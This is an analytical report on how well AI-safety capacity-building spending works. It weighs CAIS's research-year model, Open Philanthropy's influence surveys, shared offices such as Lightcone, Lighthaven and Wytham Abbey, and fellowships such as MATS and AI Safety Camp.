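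Whether these programmes beat direct funding depends heavily on how able the funded scientist is assumed to be. CAIS assumed ten times the average ability, reasoning that a funder could reliably pick somebody exceptional, but assumed roughly average ability for most of the students. If the scientist also had average ability, direct funding would produce about 17 QARYs per $1 million, slightly fewer than the undergraduate course's 19. Under CAIS's assumption, direct funding produces nine times as many QARYs as the course.

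The estimates for professional events are even less reliable. The social event cost about $15 a person, so its 150 QARYs come to more than 0.4 of a research year per attendee. CAIS got this figure by assuming that the event would shift attendees' research very slightly towards safety and that the shift would last for years. Professors count as ten scientists each, so a small change in their work adds up quickly. Nobody had measured the change, and when a reader asked where the numbers came from, CAIS said it had asked people who knew the programmes what they thought participants worked on before and afterwards. It hoped to survey participants in future.

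Other readers had similar trouble with the student model. One asked which inputs reflected CAIS's own opinions and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. Another could not see how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years, until CAIS explained that it had multiplied tenfold ability by tenfold relevance and then reduced the result a little for time and productivity. A third looked for the tenfold ability in the published code and found only values of one.

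CAIS calls the assumptions first guesses and says the results could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics matter. QARYs also don't count the work of politicians or lobbyists, so a policy fellowship could look worthless however good it was. The model is more useful for comparing similar programmes, because an error in the discount or the weights affects most of them in the same way. In those comparisons, cheap programmes for people who will soon do research score better.

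### What people in the field credit

CAIS had to guess how much programmes change people, so it would help to ask them. Open Philanthropy did this between September and November 2020. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the funder wanted to know which efforts had brought people into work on long-term risks, including AI, and helped them do more good.

Staff and advisers invited only people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable to take the survey. The rough test was whether an adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. Some advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, a very high rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Open Philanthropy offered each of them $200.

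Respondents first described what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. They could choose four factors, which did not have to involve effective altruism. They then rated 34 organisations, writings and groups. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for slight help, 3 for help and 10 for a lot of help, and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance.

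With help from advisers, staff also weighted each respondent by how valuable they expected that person's career to be, so one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with 50. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much higher. This made sense for a funder that wanted to know what had helped the most promising people, but it also built the funder's opinions into the results. OpenAI, for example, did much better after weighting, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. The survey took place shortly before a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic.

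Nearly half of the factors people listed in response to the open question clearly involved effective altruism or related ideas. The rest included factors such as a supportive family or an open-minded character. Among the 34 items, organisations got 60–70% of the credit, writings 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites 10–20%. 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university groups did well on several measures, as did the works of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. University groups received about two-thirds to three-quarters of the credit given to all groups. Four of them, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received roughly half of the total.

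Rose had thought a few efforts might plausibly matter more than 100 times as much as the others. The differences were smaller, but the best items still scored about 40 times as many points as the worst. These figures don't include cost, and a book that influenced as many people as an organisation may have cost far less.

The answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they answered in their own words. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth named one organisation, writing or group as a top influence in their own words, then ranked a different one above it on the list. People may sometimes have credited organisations they liked or knew were paying for the survey.

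Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people. Bergal reports that 60% listed, without prompting, at least one programme or organisation funded by her team among their top four influences. University groups came first at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%, the EA Global and EAGx conferences at 12%, and Yudkowsky's writing at 11%. Only six people named the Atlas Fellowship, and six named MATS, which was still new. The answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, so they are weak evidence about the programmes that funders support today.

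Bergal warns that some respondents came from organisations doing capacity building, and that people may have answered with the funder in mind. A larger problem is that both surveys mainly reached people who had entered the field or were likely to. Rose describes the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories". People who disliked a student group and never came back would not have received an invitation.

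To assess the multiplier argument, a funder needs to know what share of participants change course, but the surveys only show how many successful people were once participants. In 2023, 82 respondents credited a university group. That would be about 4% of participants if 2,000 people had passed through those groups. If 20,000 had, it would be 0.4%, and each researcher would have cost ten times as much to find.

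A former major donor to 80,000 Hours made a different objection in a comment on CEARCH's *EA meta funding landscape report*. The donor accepted that the organisation had greatly influenced the movement, but wrote that "influence is not impact". A programme can change someone's career without making the world better. Bergal acknowledges that capacity building can do harm, for example by misrepresenting important ideas or giving power to people who misuse it, and mentions Sam Bankman-Fried. She believes the benefits have been larger.

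The surveys make it hard to believe that these programmes had no effect, because respondents answered in detail, many named the same few sources, and the 2020 questionnaire asked them to think about what would have happened otherwise. The size of the effect and the cost of producing it remain unknown.

### What if there are only a few years left?

The multiplier argument seems to depend on long careers, so it should be much weaker if AI systems soon do safety research better than people. A commenter on *Is the time crunch for AI safety movement building now* drew this conclusion while the FTX Future Fund was still making grants, and asked whether people worried about short timelines should leave community building to work directly on alignment.

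The table uses CAIS's simplified example to show QARYs per $1 million for the same ten undergraduates, depending on how many years pass before research by people stops being useful.

| Human research stops being useful | No discount | 20% discount |
|---|---|---|
| After 60 years | 58 | 2.9 |
| After 10 years | 8 | 2.4 |
| After 5 years | 3 | 1.4 |
| After 3 years | 1 | 0.6 |

If only the next ten years of work count, a donor who had valued every year of a career equally would lose most of the estimated benefit, but one who had used CAIS's discount would lose less than a fifth, because the discount already gave later decades little value. A five-year limit cuts both estimates, and the benefit then depends mainly on how soon participants start work. High-school students who need six more years of education would contribute nothing in time. Work by a scientist paid this year would count in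 full under either limit, so short timelines make direct research more attractive by comparison.

A commenter on Bergal's post, who expected AI to take over most expert work around 2028, guessed that half of the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with the best AI systems as researchers. The commenter would already put less effort into recruiting beginners. One reply agreed about high-school students but said that many others, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. If that is typical, much of the case for training holds even if newcomers have only three years to contribute. But the reply relied on personal observation, and funders are most likely to notice the people who start contributing quickly.

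Another reply was that most of the benefit has never come from research, and that newcomers matter because they help other people understand AI and what to do about it. The original commenter agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. This argument justifies some programmes, but it changes their purpose. A bootcamp that teaches machine-learning research would need a different justification, or at least a different kind of graduate.

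Short timelines also mean that people who run programmes give up more by not working on AI safety directly. One founder of a college AI safety club came to regret much of the time it took, and thought that working directly on the problem had done significantly more good. Student organisers are often the kind of people the field wants as researchers.

Coefficient Giving's own history supports the opposite view. In his March 2026 letter, Berger argues that "early bets compound", especially in AI safety, where the funder at first paid mainly for talent pipelines and young research centres. His main example is MATS, which received a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. Those bets had years to pay off, and he chose MATS knowing how it had turned out. He also quotes the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider's remark that people underestimate what they can do in five or ten years, but wonders in a footnote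 how true this will remain as AI speeds up.

For several years Berger expected AI progress to slow down, and he writes that people who expect advanced AI soon have predicted its progress much better than he did. Claire Zabel, who used to lead the movement-building team, is now building a team to prepare for the possibility that little time is left. But Berger also wants staff to start organisations that could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028.

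These plans are consistent with each other if the important years are roughly 2027 to 2030. An organisation cannot hire fifty good people in the month it needs them, so someone has to start building it earlier, even if it will have less than a decade to grow. Expanding existing groups is safer if the critical period is only a year away, while student groups and even high-school programmes become reasonable again if it is ten or more years away.

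Bergal's list of projects she would like to see partly reflects this, with programmes for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area and introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics, many of whom could act on what they learn straight away. But she also wants more retreats for university students, and describes university groups and workshops for young people as still extremely neglected relative to their past results. Her case for students who are several years from their first job depends on either longer timelines or their starting work before they graduate.

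## What do shared offices and venues achieve?

Donors have paid for venues that can host the retreats and workshops Bergal wants more of, and for offices, since many of the people these events attract later need a place to work. The main argument for an office is that people who work near each other have conversations that nobody would have scheduled. Newcomers may also learn faster if they can question an experienced researcher over lunch, and people living on grants get colleagues without having an employer. A venue mostly saves organisers effort, because it already has bedrooms, whiteboards and a caterer.

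Students at Yale tried a small version of the office as a cheap test of whether a common room would help their group. They modelled it on the mathematics lounge, which *Yale EA got an office. How did it go?* describes as the default place for mathematicians to collaborate.

Research on scientists in other fields gives the argument some support. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018), Christian Catalini used the forced moves of laboratories during asbestos removal on the Jussieu campus in Paris to compare pairs that became neighbours with pairs that did not. Neighbours became more than three times as likely to do research together, and they grew more alike in the topics they studied and the papers they cited. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers at Harvard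 Medical School to 90-minute sessions where they described their work. Pairs who shared a session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together.

If 90 minutes in a room with the right people can start a collaboration, a good event may provide much of what an office does at far lower cost. But the participants were established scientists, so the results are less informative about newcomers. Joint projects are also not necessarily better than solo ones.

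### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone Infrastructure opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI safety, effective altruism and the ideas of the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason. The team did not know whether anyone wanted an office, so it rented space from WeWork and had the office ready in three weeks. FAR.AI, AI Impacts and Encultured made it their main office, and MATS scholars worked there for two and a half months at a time.

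Lightcone's own estimates of the cost were:

| Item | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $70,000 | $840,000 |
| Food and drink | $35,000 | $420,000 |
| Contractors | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Lightcone's staff time | about $6,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | about $116,000 | about $1.4 million |

The team estimated that it paid about one and a half times the rent it needed to, partly to be able to leave within two months. That flexibility cost roughly $280,000 a year. The staff-time figure is a guess and looks low, since four people worked on the offices and their successor.

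Forum comments give higher totals. One total is $2.2 million a year, which counts the $75,000 for staff time every month instead of once a year. Another, from a discussion of Lightcone's 2022 accounts, is $3 million for the offices' operating costs. Nobody in that exchange explained the difference, and the larger figure may include spending not listed above.

The cost per user depends on who counts as a user. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices, including 200 to 300 who were guests, came to parties or visited outside the period covered by its 2022 keycard records. That leaves about 300 keycard holders in 2022, at about $4,700 each, though many were not there all year. The cost per regular user would be $14,000 a year if there were 100 of them, or $28,000 if there were 50.

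Lightcone announced the closure in January 2023 and shut the offices on 24 March. The main reason was Habryka's doubts about the surrounding community, not money. He told members that the offices were worth running only if that community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted that it was on track even before FTX collapsed, and doubted it much more afterwards. He thought FTX's conduct was only somewhat worse than the community's usual behaviour, which he described as too loose with honesty and too ready to pursue aggressive plans that seemed to have good consequences. He could no longer justify work that would "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us".

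Habryka feared accelerating AI itself, among other things. He believed that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had done much of the research that brought advanced AI closer. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and he guessed that it had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so attracted investment. He also thought a lot of alignment research was hard to distinguish from work that only made models more capable. He thought Anthropic's strategy required trusting its leaders, and he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than he had been to judge that of FTX's leaders.

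None of this was specific to the offices, and Habryka was unsure about much of it. When a reader asked whether the community had brought advanced AI forward by more than ten years, he put the chance at about 3%. But an office that makes everybody in a field more productive also helps the people in it who do harm, so a host with his beliefs had a good reason to stop hosting.

Other reasons concerned the offices' social effects. Habryka thought that Lightcone and Constellation, Berkeley's other large shared office, had worsened the local competition for status. He worried about being left out of some inner circle, even though he ran one of the two offices. He had also given in to strong social pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people, which he thought was probably "a terrible mistake". Several alignment researchers told him they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley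 or while keeping their distance from its social scene. Some useful ideas, such as slowing AI down, had become hard to discuss, and influential people asked him to remove LessWrong posts without first arguing against them.

His colleague Ben Pace, who managed the offices, said the team invited people whose work it respected, but also people in good standing in the wider community, for example because a major funder supported them. By the last year, community standing decided most cases. Pace did not think that many of the people admitted this way had done great work or cared much about ethics. One person he interviewed said they often could not tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or were working out how to get rewarded. When a reader objected that Lightcone could have chosen its members more carefully, Pace replied that the offices were meant to serve the whole community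 and that Lightcone had no right to decide alone who belonged to it. The offices therefore turned away some people the founders found interesting and admitted others the founders did not respect.

Pace was also disappointed by what members did for each other. He saw few new projects except between people who already had a long history together. The exceptions included a regular series of mathematics talks and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how AI systems acquire values. He found an office hard to experiment with, because a host who has promised people desks mostly has to leave them alone. He would rather have met MATS scholars at a four-day workshop and then invested in a few of them than housed a whole group for months. Lightcone was also preparing a second site, and Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week at each site to understand it.

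Habryka suspected that some of his complaints came from his own discomfort as the community became more professional. He disliked that people in the field were increasingly expected to have advanced machine-learning skills, and that effective altruist recruiting had pushed aside the rationality community, which he preferred. This makes it harder to judge how far to trust his list of harms, but he gave up a lot by making the decision and had little to gain by exaggerating.

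Some users valued the offices highly. One MATS participant wrote that being surrounded by alignment researchers made them learn more than three times as fast as they had in a place where nobody else worked on alignment. The participant was also in a training programme at the time, so the office accounts for only part of the difference. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other members, for about 45 minutes each. They described benefits he had not known about, and he became more hopeful about building something similar in future.

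According to a commenter on LessWrong, the organisations in the building raised money from the same funders within weeks to pay for a replacement. FAR.AI later ran its own coworking space in Berkeley, FAR Labs. The tenants clearly wanted an office. The quick replacement also suggests that the field would have lost little without Lightcone's office, at least once the tenants existed and knew each other.

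### Lighthaven

Lightcone had by then bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel in Berkeley, with a loan of about $16.5 million from Jaan Tallinn. It borrowed another $3.3 million for building work. The hotel is now Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings with more than 30 bedrooms.

A reader later asked why Lightcone had closed one building because it might be harmful and then prioritised a grander one. Pace answered that the team had never decided that meeting in person was unimportant, but that it regretted which community it had invested in and had changed the kind of space. In 2023 he had imagined something like a continuous festival, with workshops and retreats for different audiences and perhaps a small office for independent researchers. Lighthaven is close to that. Outside organisations run nearly all the events and pay to stay for a few days or months.

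When Lighthaven opened for bookings, its operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, quoted $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences, and $25 to $75 per person for parties. Groups whose work Lightcone admires can get large discounts or a free stay, while clients whose alternatives are expensive may pay more. An employee said Lighthaven would happily do business with people of any worldview, and that agreeing with them mattered mainly when deciding whom to subsidise.

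Charging clients more than an event costs answers part of Habryka's objection to the offices, because Lightcone doesn't subsidize those clients and so need not believe in their cause. But the event still happens, and perhaps goes better than it would have elsewhere. Critics have objected to Lighthaven hosting an event at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke.

Lightcone Infrastructure used a more unusual pricing method for organisations it already knew. It asked organisers for the highest price at which they would still choose Lighthaven over their next-best option, worked out what the event would cost to host, and charged the price halfway between. If an event cost $20,000 to host and its organiser would pay up to $40,000, the price would be $30,000, and the organiser and Lightcone would each gain $10,000.

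As in this example, organisers on average put the value at about twice the cost, or a third more than the price they paid. Lightcone applied that ratio of value to price to all of Lighthaven's event revenue in 2025, about $3.1 million, and estimated a value of $4.1 million. Lighthaven's expenses that year were about $3.6 million.

This is better evidence than a satisfaction score, because organisers were putting a price on the venue. They also had a reason to name a low figure, because a high one would cost them money. But many of them spend donors' money, and an organiser can find a venue well worth its price even if the event does nothing for AI safety. Lightcone acknowledges this limit and argues that Lighthaven deserves support from anyone who would already fund the organisations that use it.

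Lighthaven's main financial problem is its debt. It earned about $3.2 million in 2025, including revenue besides events, and its expenses included $1 million of interest on Tallinn's loan. It would have made about $600,000 without the interest, but instead needed about $400,000 from donors, who also covered $1 million of interest that Lightcone had put off from 2024. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* puts the previous year's support for Lighthaven at about $500,000 for more than 35 programmes and large events, a subsidy of roughly $14,000 each.

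Lightcone expected Lighthaven's revenue to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026, which would still leave a gap unless costs fell. It needed about $2 million in donations for all its projects, including LessWrong, and warned that with less than $1.4 million it would probably close and start to sell the campus. The fundraiser's page shows $1,457,155, just above that minimum. Coefficient Giving no longer helps, because Good Ventures decided to leave this area of work. Lightcone has stayed open and launched Lightcone Commons in 2026, but a venue that covers its running costs can still lose its building if donors stop paying the interest.

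### Wytham Abbey

In April 2022 Effective Ventures, the charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought Wytham Abbey as a venue for conferences and workshops. It paid £14.9 million ($18.6 million) for the manor house, which is near Oxford and more than 500 years old, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Wytham Abbey, the £15 Million Castle Effective Altruism Must Sell* (2024). Open Philanthropy gave £17.3 million for the purchase, renovation and running costs. The two organisations agreed to sell the house if it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives.

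The plan was to model the house on conference centres such as the Rockefeller Foundation's at Bellagio, in Italy, and stop hiring private venues. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who sought the funding, thought beforehand that it might save a moderate amount compared with renting or cost slightly more, depending on how much people used it.

One forum commenter roughly estimated that owning a house like the abbey might cost 5% of its value a year, or about $750,000, while lodging 25 people in Oxford for four nights might cost $20,000. On those numbers, the abbey had to replace nearly 40 such retreats a year to save money on lodging, not counting event staff.

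Critics objected to how the Wytham Abbey purchase was decided as well as to its price. One wrote in *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* that the issue was "Not about appearing virtuous, but about being virtuous", and wanted better decision processes and more transparency. Another pointed out that £15 million would buy millions of bed nets. Berger, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, later regretted not objecting. He had not foreseen that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and hurt people who had nothing to do with it.

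Max Daniel, now Coefficient Giving's chief of staff, evaluated the project for Open Philanthropy. He found that the house saved money on events that would have happened anyway, made other events possible, and led to better conversations because it was secluded. The running costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy would pay for these benefits, though they would comfortably have met the standard it used before FTX collapsed, when money seemed plentiful. Daniel then considered whether the house would improve, which he found less clear-cut, and whether the capital would do more good elsewhere, and he recommended selling the house.

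Habryka suspected that the real reason for closing the abbey was public relations. He argued in the comments on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* that closing it made no economic sense, because the house would either stand empty for years or sell at a huge loss. Daniel replied that reputation was among his top ten considerations but not his top three. He also admitted that he expected leaders or donors to look unusually hard at any proposal to keep funding the abbey, and that this probably affected how much time he spent looking for ways to save it. Reputation may therefore have mattered more than his ranking suggests.

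The house went on the market in May 2024 and sold in November 2025. It fetched £5.95 million, 60% less than Effective Ventures had paid, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m*. If the project spent its whole grant, about two years of events cost donors a net £11.4 million, enough to lodge about 750 retreats at the commenter's price. Habryka was right about the loss, but that does not prove keeping the house would have been better, since its upkeep would have continued and nobody knew whether prices would recover.

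The abbey had satisfied users too. One organiser held a research retreat there in 2023 for alignment researchers and scientists who study active inference, a theory of how brains and other systems predict the world. He found it valuable for his own work and regretted losing the venue. He also disclosed that he had friends on all sides and led an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy. Cotton-Barratt thought the abbey had hosted fewer excellent events than he had hoped, but that continuing the project might have looked wise by the early 2030s.

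Lighthaven and Wytham cost similar amounts to buy, and a reader of Lighthaven's announcement asked whether there was any moral difference between them. Another replied that Lightcone had been open about its plans from early on. They also differed in practice, because Wytham hosted events for free, so a full calendar was weak evidence of how much the events were worth to their organisers. Lighthaven's clients pay most of its costs, so its managers find out quickly if clients stop wanting the venue.

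### Harvard Square and cheaper offices

Open Philanthropy also granted $16.5 million for an office in Harvard Square, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard Square Coworking Space* records the first grant, $8.9 million in August 2022, for refurbishment and a five-year lease. People often cite only this grant, which is about half the total. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Harvard Square Coworking Space* records another $7.6 million in April 2023. The office was leased, so unlike with Wytham, there was no building to sell afterwards.

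Ahmid and Michel, who managed the project for Effective Ventures, planned an office with one area for student outreach and another, probably on a different floor, for about 50 professionals. They argued that a first-class office would attract able people to work near students at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that persuading even some of those students to choose high-impact careers would be very valuable. They also expected the office to connect the effective altruist organisations already in Boston.

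The organizers hoped to open the Harvard Square space in the first half of 2023. *Effective Ventures Harvard Square Renovation*, by the design firm Corgan, describes a finished space of 14,382 square feet across three historic buildings, with a large café, a podcast studio, a meditation room and lighting that follows the body's daily rhythm. Readers of the original announcement asked for updates several times. There appears to be no public count of users or evaluation like Daniel's, so outside donors cannot tell whether the space attracted the students it was meant for.

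The price is easier to judge from the funder's smaller grants. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Canada — Toronto Coworking Space* reproduces the record of one, for a Toronto office for about 15 people working on AI safety.

| Office | Cost | Users | Cost per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices | $1.4 million a year | about 300 keycard holders, many not there all year | $4,700 |
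| Toronto | $135,000 for one year | about 15 planned | $9,000 |
| Harvard Square | $16.5 million, with a five-year lease | about 50 planned | $66,000 |

The last figure overstates the cost of a desk, because the money also paid for the student area, café and event space. Even so, a place for students to meet could have cost much less. Open Philanthropy spent $250,000 to rent and refurbish a temporary office for the Harvard AI Safety Team for a year, compared with $3.3 million a year for the Harvard Square space.

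Constellation, FAR Labs and LISA are closer in purpose to the Lightcone Offices, since each brings together people from several organisations and chooses whom to admit. Constellation also houses fellows sponsored by AI companies. LISA hosts training programmes as well as resident researchers, so dividing its grant by the number of desks would overstate the cost per desk. Selection is part of these offices' appeal, because members want to meet people worth talking to, but it also causes the exclusion that troubled Habryka.

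The EA Hotel, officially the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), gives people free or subsidised lodging while they study or work on a project. It is in Blackpool, an English seaside town where property is cheap. It suits somebody who needs a few months without rent, but residents will meet fewer senior researchers there than in Berkeley or London.

Some offices may not need donors. In early 2025, organisers proposed a venue for 100 to 200 people in a San Francisco building where an earlier tenant had run a coworking space for AI start-ups. That tenant had made a profit but left because the business was too small to interest investors.

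### What usage counts and testimonials miss

Keycard records show that people used an office, but not how much they benefited, which depends on where they would have worked otherwise. Without the Lightcone Offices, some users would have worked alone at home, and others would have rented a room near the same colleagues. The benefit could be large for the first group and close to nothing for the second.

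Testimonials come mostly from people who got in and stayed. Lighthaven's announcement quotes delighted organisers, as venue announcements usually do, and 360 of the more than 600 people at its 2025 writers' festival rated the venue 9.1 on average. Such surveys leave out the awkward people Habryka turned away and the researchers who left Berkeley to think more clearly. Habryka guesses that about 1% of the 1,000 most important conversations in the Bay Area in 2025, or about ten, took place at Lighthaven events, but nobody could check which ones.

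Output is a little easier to measure. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to spend a month at Lighthaven publishing something every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, and their posts received an average vote score of 50, compared with 28 for everyone else's. But people who pay for a month of writing were probably already keen and capable writers, and popularity on LessWrong is a weak measure of usefulness to AI safety.

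An office with more suitable applicants than desks could learn more about its effects by choosing among them at random. A year later, it could compare the joint projects, jobs and published work of applicants who got desks with those of applicants who didn't, much as the Harvard experiment compared grant applications. The groups would be small, and some rejected applicants would find desks elsewhere, which would show how replaceable the office was. Even a good trial would miss the harms that led Habryka to close his offices, because if the whole field becomes more conformist or builds dangerous AI sooner, that affects the people without desks too.

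## What do fellowships and summer programmes achieve?

A fellowship introduces newcomers to senior colleagues, as a shared office might, and also gives them a supervisor, a project and enough money to live on for a few months. Its results should be easier to measure than an office's, because organisers know whom they admitted and turned away, and anyone can usually look up where those people work now.

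### How a research fellowship runs

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, publishes more about itself than most fellowships do. Applications for its January 2027 cohort closed on 6 September 2026. Applicants chose one or more broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy, wrote two long answers and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who passed this stage in the empirical track then took further tests, which could include three to five hours of coding.

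People who pass this stage apply to individual mentors or small groups of mentors. Mentors set their own interviews and tasks and rank the applicants they want, while applicants rank the mentors. MATS combines the rankings and sends each successful applicant one offer. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors decide who gets in because they work unpaid and Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, regards them as the programme's main clients.

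MATS fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, with the rest in London. They receive $1,600 a week, and MATS also pays for travel, housing, a desk, weekday lunches and dinners, and computing.

Each fellow has a research project and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager employed by MATS, who helps with obstacles and grant applications. Mentors from Anthropic pitch project ideas at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, mentor and fellow choose a project together. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium.

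A MATS fellow with a strong project and a mentor's endorsement can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. MATS accepts about 80% of these extension applications and says about 75% of all fellows stay on. So for most fellows, the fellowship is closer to a junior research job than to a summer course.

### Where MATS fellows end up

The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Cohorts now have around 100 fellows, and in 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, or about 300 places. It admitted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application.

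In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger repeated MATS's claim that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. He also disclosed that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager. On its website, MATS now reports 75% for people who took part before 2026, but doesn't explain which jobs count or how it traced people. The figure may be lower because newer alumni were still looking for work, or because some older ones had left the field.

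The most detailed account is a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, which got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. By their own classification, 78% of respondents were in safety, including 49% who were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. The 78% therefore counts someone living on a short grant in the same way as a permanent employee.

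Because the response rate was low, the true share working in safety could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply worked in safety, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS's later figures make the lower end unlikely, but they don't show what the fellowship contributed.

In the survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a LessWrong post. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and someone who thinks their paper would very likely have appeared anyway can still answer "possibly". The 78% may also include some of the 24% who said that MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month.

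Among alumni, 82% said that a significant part or most of the value came from their peers, compared with 72% for mentorship, and 63% met a research collaborator. A few thought the experience had done them little good. One felt out of place in the field and less interested in it afterwards, but wondered whether this was useful to learn.

Averages may also miss the programmes' largest effects. About 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. If he is right, MATS helped create jobs for many other researchers, and a survey that counts him as one person working in safety misses most of that benefit.

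MATS ran another alumni survey in 2025 and got 123 replies. Engaged and successful alumni were most likely to reply, so *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the data, treats the results as an upper limit. Respondents most often credited MATS with better skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Better skills make someone a better researcher, but a stronger CV or a reference may only help them get a job ahead of someone equally able. Even so, employers save time if MATS has already identified good candidates.

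A place at MATS has become expensive. Around the start of 2024, MATS put the cost at about $35,000 per fellow, excluding staff time, and each extra fellow added between $22,000 and $25,000. In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that it had recently cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30 because of feedback from alumni. The stipend is now back at $40 an hour, and each fellow in the next summer cohort will also get $24,000 for computing. The stipend and computing budget alone come to $43,200 per fellow.

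Extensions add to the cost of a fellowship. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* records $2.3 million for one cohort's extensions, or about $31,000 per fellow if 75 stayed on. The full cost of a fellow who takes an extension may therefore be well above $70,000.

### Other ways to train people

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a bootcamp that teaches machine-learning engineering to about 30 people at a time. Participants learn skills for a later fellowship or job, so publications would be a poor measure of its success. One 2023 MATS fellow would have preferred to do MATS a year later, after learning more machine learning at ARENA.

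Open Philanthropy gave ARENA about $1.04 million in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. That would be about $35,000 per participant if the grant paid for one round of 30 people, or about $12,000 if it paid for three such rounds.

ERA, in Cambridge, England, and Pivotal run seasonal research fellowships closer in design to MATS. Their alumni's careers suggest that some fellows move from one programme to another. Among 84 ERA alumni, 20% went on to another late-stage fellowship, compared with 15% of 67 Pivotal alumni and 7% of 218 MATS alumni. ERA's rate may be higher because it takes people at an earlier stage, or because its alumni find it harder to get a job straight away.

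About a fifth of 647 alumni of nine such fellowships had done more than one. A second placement may be a sensible way to spend six months changing careers, but several programmes can then count the same researcher as a success. Adding up their results would overstate how many people the programmes had collectively brought into the field.

Constellation runs the Astra Fellowship from its Berkeley office, so fellows work near many of the people who might later hire them. This makes it especially hard to separate the fellowship's effect from the office's. Constellation also works with Kairos, a nonprofit that runs several training programmes, on the Generator Residency. That programme is for generalists, people who can run projects and organisations without being researchers.

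Programmes for school pupils are the hardest to judge. MATS takes nobody under 18, while the Atlas Fellowship's students were still years away from doing research. Few people credited Atlas in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, but that would be likely so early on even if the programme worked. A fair test would have to follow its applicants, including those it rejected, into their mid-twenties.

### The study of AI Safety Camp

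AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018, is one of the cheapest programmes and has cost roughly $600 to $3,000 per participant. Participants work part time on a research project in small teams, and the camp has been online since the early editions. The ninth edition, in early 2024, had 130 participants in 26 teams and only two organisers.

AI Safety Camp's organisers were running out of money and had warned that the camp might close when they commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate how many participants became safety researchers who otherwise would not have. They thought that a camp lasting a few weeks could do little to make existing researchers work harder or better, so most of its benefit had to come from adding researchers.

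They mainly examined the publications of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. These camps were held online, and enough time had passed for participants to publish other work.

- Of the 101 people, 21 had no publications before the camp and at least one on AI or AI safety afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that followed from it.
- Holton and Yagudin then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. This left eight, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

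The report also includes a survey of participants from all the camps, which got only 24 replies. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, although the report gives the number as five elsewhere. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Four out of 24 is 17%, but grateful participants may have been more likely to reply. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the share would be four out of all 249 participants, or 1.6%.

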